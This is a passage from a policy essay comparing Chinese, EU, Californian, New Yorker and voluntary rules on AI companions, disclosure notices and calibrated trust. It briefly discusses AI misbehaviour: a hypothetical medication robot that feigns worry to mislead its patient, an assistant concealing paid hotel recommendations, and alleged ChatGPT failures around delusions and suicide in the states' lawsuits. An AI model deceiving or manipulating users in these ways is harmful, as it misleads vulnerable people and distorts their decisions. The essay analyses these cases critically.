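Companies must give minors a special mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. These protections depend on companies knowing which users are minors. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, children can bypass age checks by registering with an adult's identity number or phone number.

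The measures require a company to contact a user's guardian or emergency contact if she clearly shows that she may harm herself, so a companion cannot honestly promise to keep that secret. A company that wants to deserve her trust should tell her this before she confides in the companion. The measures also ban content that conflicts with "core socialist values" or promotes "historical nihilism", a term for disapproved accounts of the past. A companion that complies will therefore not be fully candid on some subjects, even if it protects its user well from dependence.

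### What happened when the rules took effect

Companies went further than the text required. Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. Just Security reports that around 15 July, ten days after announcing the change, both shut down the personas their users had built. Tencent's app Yuanbao had done the same on 30 June. Some users mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives, and some parents were relieved.

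The measures do not ban AI companions for adults, but companies must judge for themselves what counts as continuing emotional interaction, and removing personas was the safest way to comply. The measures also require notice of a closure but set no notice period. Ten days' notice is very little for someone who has talked to the same persona every day for two years. On the relational view, trust grows out of a shared history, so a rule against harmful attachment should also govern how companies end existing attachments.

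ByteDance, which makes Doubao, directed users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. In Maoxiang's mode for minors, only four personas remain, all tutors or homework helpers. Smaller apps kept running, so some users may have moved to services that regulators watch less closely.

The fines in China's rules on AI companions are unlikely to deter a large company. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine at about $30,000, which applies only to violations that harm someone's life or health. A service must undergo a safety assessment once it reaches 100,000 monthly users, and the maximum fine for a service of that size works out to two yuan per user. But other laws may impose larger penalties, and regulators can order a company to stop the service. App stores must also check that a companion app has completed its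 assessment before they list it. This check gives the rules more force than the fines do, although the assessment has no separate heading for dependence.

*New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) quotes an expert who expects the measures to turn companies away from maximising engagement. It is too early to tell whether they will. Regulators could find out by requiring companies to publish how long people use their AI companions and how often those users see friends, before and after a design change.

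### The European Union's AI Act

Several articles of the European Union's AI Act bear on trust. Article 50 requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this requirement is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid over-reliance and "calibrate their trust". However, the required notice contains no information about how reliable the system is.

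Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, one prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough. A line in the terms and conditions does not count, and neither does calling the system an "assistant". The Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings, including companion apps, health and financial advice, and long conversations with people in distress. A system also has to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

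Providers can omit the notice if the machine's nature is obvious, as with a coding tool sold only to professional developers. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly. For example, a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal needs a notice because people might be unsure what it is. An AI agent that negotiates or makes bookings has to reveal that it is an AI and whom it acts for.

The medication robot from the invented case could comply with Article 50 and still mislead its patient. She already knows that it is a robot, so she would learn nothing from the notice and could still falsely believe that the robot worries about her. Similarly, an assistant can announce that it is an AI without mentioning that hotels pay for its recommendations, although EU consumer law separately prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics.

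Article 5 is more relevant to the patient's problem. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The robot's false worry might meet these conditions if it led her to take extra doses of a blood thinner, but probably not if the medicine was a mild painkiller. Article 5 is therefore much weaker than a strict rule against deception. The article also bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that are likely to cause significant harm.

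Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can override the output. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine automatically or too much. This is the Act's most direct response to over-reliance. But an overseer who knows that people tend to over-rely still doesn't know which outputs are wrong. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a warning to check the AI's advice also made people use less of its good advice. Article 14 does not mention the opposite bias, rejecting a machine that is right. Article 15 is more useful here because it requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions.

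The AI Act's duties on automation bias and stated accuracy do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, replacing 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028.

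The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendment did not delay them or the general start of Article 50 on 2 August 2026. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that this extension did not cover the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. Breaking Article 50 can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

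### California and New York

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026 to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship with her. The operator has to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. The operator also needs a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot has to remind her every three hours that she should take a break and that it is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

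New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers companions that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. They must detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users of all ages that they are not human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and then every three hours.

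Neither law forbids a company from making adults dependent on a companion. In *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence*, the media scholar Xin (2026) attributes this to a difference in outlook: American lawmakers let adults decide what relationships to have with a machine and step in only in extreme cases, whereas Chinese regulators start from the user's vulnerability and try to build social values into the design. The American approach respects autonomy better as long as users know what they are choosing, but it does little for someone who became dependent gradually without ever deciding to.

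Reminders that depend on continuous use also miss some heavy users. Someone who has six 50-minute conversations a day with an AI companion spends five hours with it but never triggers China's two-hour reminder. In New York, the same person may see only one notice a day.

### Voluntary standards

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016 and revised it in 2023. Designers who follow it look for ethical hazards much as they would for physical ones, such as sharp edges, and then reduce the risk. The ethical hazards include deception, addiction to robots and unnecessary anthropomorphism. Like the EPSRC principles, the guide allows humanlike features for a good purpose, but the designer has to identify that purpose and consider who might misunderstand the robot.

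IEEE 7001, published in 2021 by the engineers' association IEEE, sets testable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for each of several groups, including users, accident investigators and the general public. For users, a manual meets only a low level. At level 3, users can ask the machine to explain what it has just done, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a situation they describe. If accurate, such explanations would help a patient far more than a label that reads "AI". The standard does not fix one level for every machine, so a company can comply and still choose a low level for users.

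Another standard, IEEE 7014 (2024), covers systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotions, such as the medication robot when it simulates worry. All three standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

| Rule | Main principle | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Prevention of harm, including dependence | Continuing emotional interaction | Avoid causing dependence, step in during crises, let users leave |
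| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Non-deception | AI that deals directly with people, unless this is obvious | Tell them that it is AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Prevention of harm | High-risk AI | Help overseers to notice over-reliance and override the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Autonomy and prevention of harm | Manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm | Do not sell or use the system |
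| California, SB 243 | Non-deception and prevention of harm | Companion chatbots | Disclose AI if users could be misled, prevent suicide content, remind minors |
| New York | Non-deception and prevention of harm | Companions that remember users and discuss feelings | Remind all users, refer those at risk of suicide |
| BS 8611 | Prevention of harm | A designer's choice to follow it | Find and reduce ethical hazards |
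| IEEE 7001 | Accountability | A designer's choice to follow it | Meet a stated level of transparency for each group |

### Does it help to tell people that they are dealing with a machine?

The most common duty in these laws is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. This notice can make a large difference to people who would otherwise think they were talking to a person. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues reported a field experiment in which a financial company called more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not say they were machines sold as much as experienced staff did. When the chatbot said it was a machine at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

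Customers had a right to know, but their reaction was not calibrated to the chatbot's ability, which was the same in both conditions. The experiment does not show that they were wrong to hang up, however, since a purchase that benefits the seller may be bad for the buyer. People have also become much more used to talking to AI since 2019, so the effect may now be smaller.

Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a similar drawback in the same year, using a repeated game in which both players do better if they cooperate. Software was better than human players at getting people to cooperate, but only while those people believed it was human.

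Notices seem to matter less when people are judging an argument. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy. Some participants learned that an AI had written the message, others read that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Most people believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

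Users who open a chatbot on purpose also learn nothing new from a notice that it is an AI. Shaw and Nave's participants knew they were consulting an AI and still followed most of its wrong answers. Likewise, the people who followed a robot through smoke could see that it was a robot.

Even a notice that makes people more cautious may not improve their decisions. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 times in 100, and a user follows 80% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. If a notice lowers that to 60%, she follows two fewer wrong answers and 18 fewer right ones. She benefits only if following a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as following a right one does good, and in that case she should not rely on the chatbot at all. To make better decisions, she needs to know which answers are likely to be wrong.

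People are entitled to know whether they are talking to a person, even if knowing does not make their trust more accurate. So none of this is a reason to drop the first notice, though the case for repeating it is weaker.

### Can reminders harm people in distress?

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users that a companion chatbot isn't human may backfire. Many users already know this, and some confide in the chatbot because it isn't human and they expect it not to judge them. Reminding an isolated person that her only source of support isn't human could make her feel more alone.

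Some indirect evidence supports them. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported in 2024 that AI-written replies made people feel more "heard" than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from an AI. The participants were not in crisis, and the experiment tested a label on one reply, not repeated reminders. It shows that a label can reduce comfort, but not that reminders cause serious harm.

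In China, a company must display a pop-up saying that the content is AI-generated when it finds signs that a user is over-dependent. The European Commission names emotional distress as a reason for periodic reminders. A distressed user could therefore receive a comforting message and then a notice that a machine wrote it, which is bad timing if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right.

China's two-hour reminder avoids this problem because it only has to tell people to watch the time. Companies could also add something useful to the required notice, such as a suggestion to ring a friend the user has mentioned. To find out what works, researchers could give everyone the opening notice and randomly vary whether later reminders mention the chatbot's nature, the time spent or a person to contact. They would need to measure loneliness and contact with other people over several months, with clinicians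 ready to step in. Until someone runs such a trial, lawmakers have little basis for choosing two hours, three hours or any other interval.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

A company can disclose that its product is an AI and still mislead people about how safe it is, which is roughly what several American states accuse OpenAI of doing. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florida had sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

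OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The central question is whether its protections match what it told the public, and they could lead the industry without doing so. The allegations remain unproven, and the company also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

The dispute, like the California ruling on Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot", is about whether a company's claims led people to trust a product more than it deserved. To decide, a court would need to compare what OpenAI told parents and other users with what its tests and incident reports showed at the time. That comparison addresses calibrated trust more directly than a notice does, but it comes only after people say they have been harmed.
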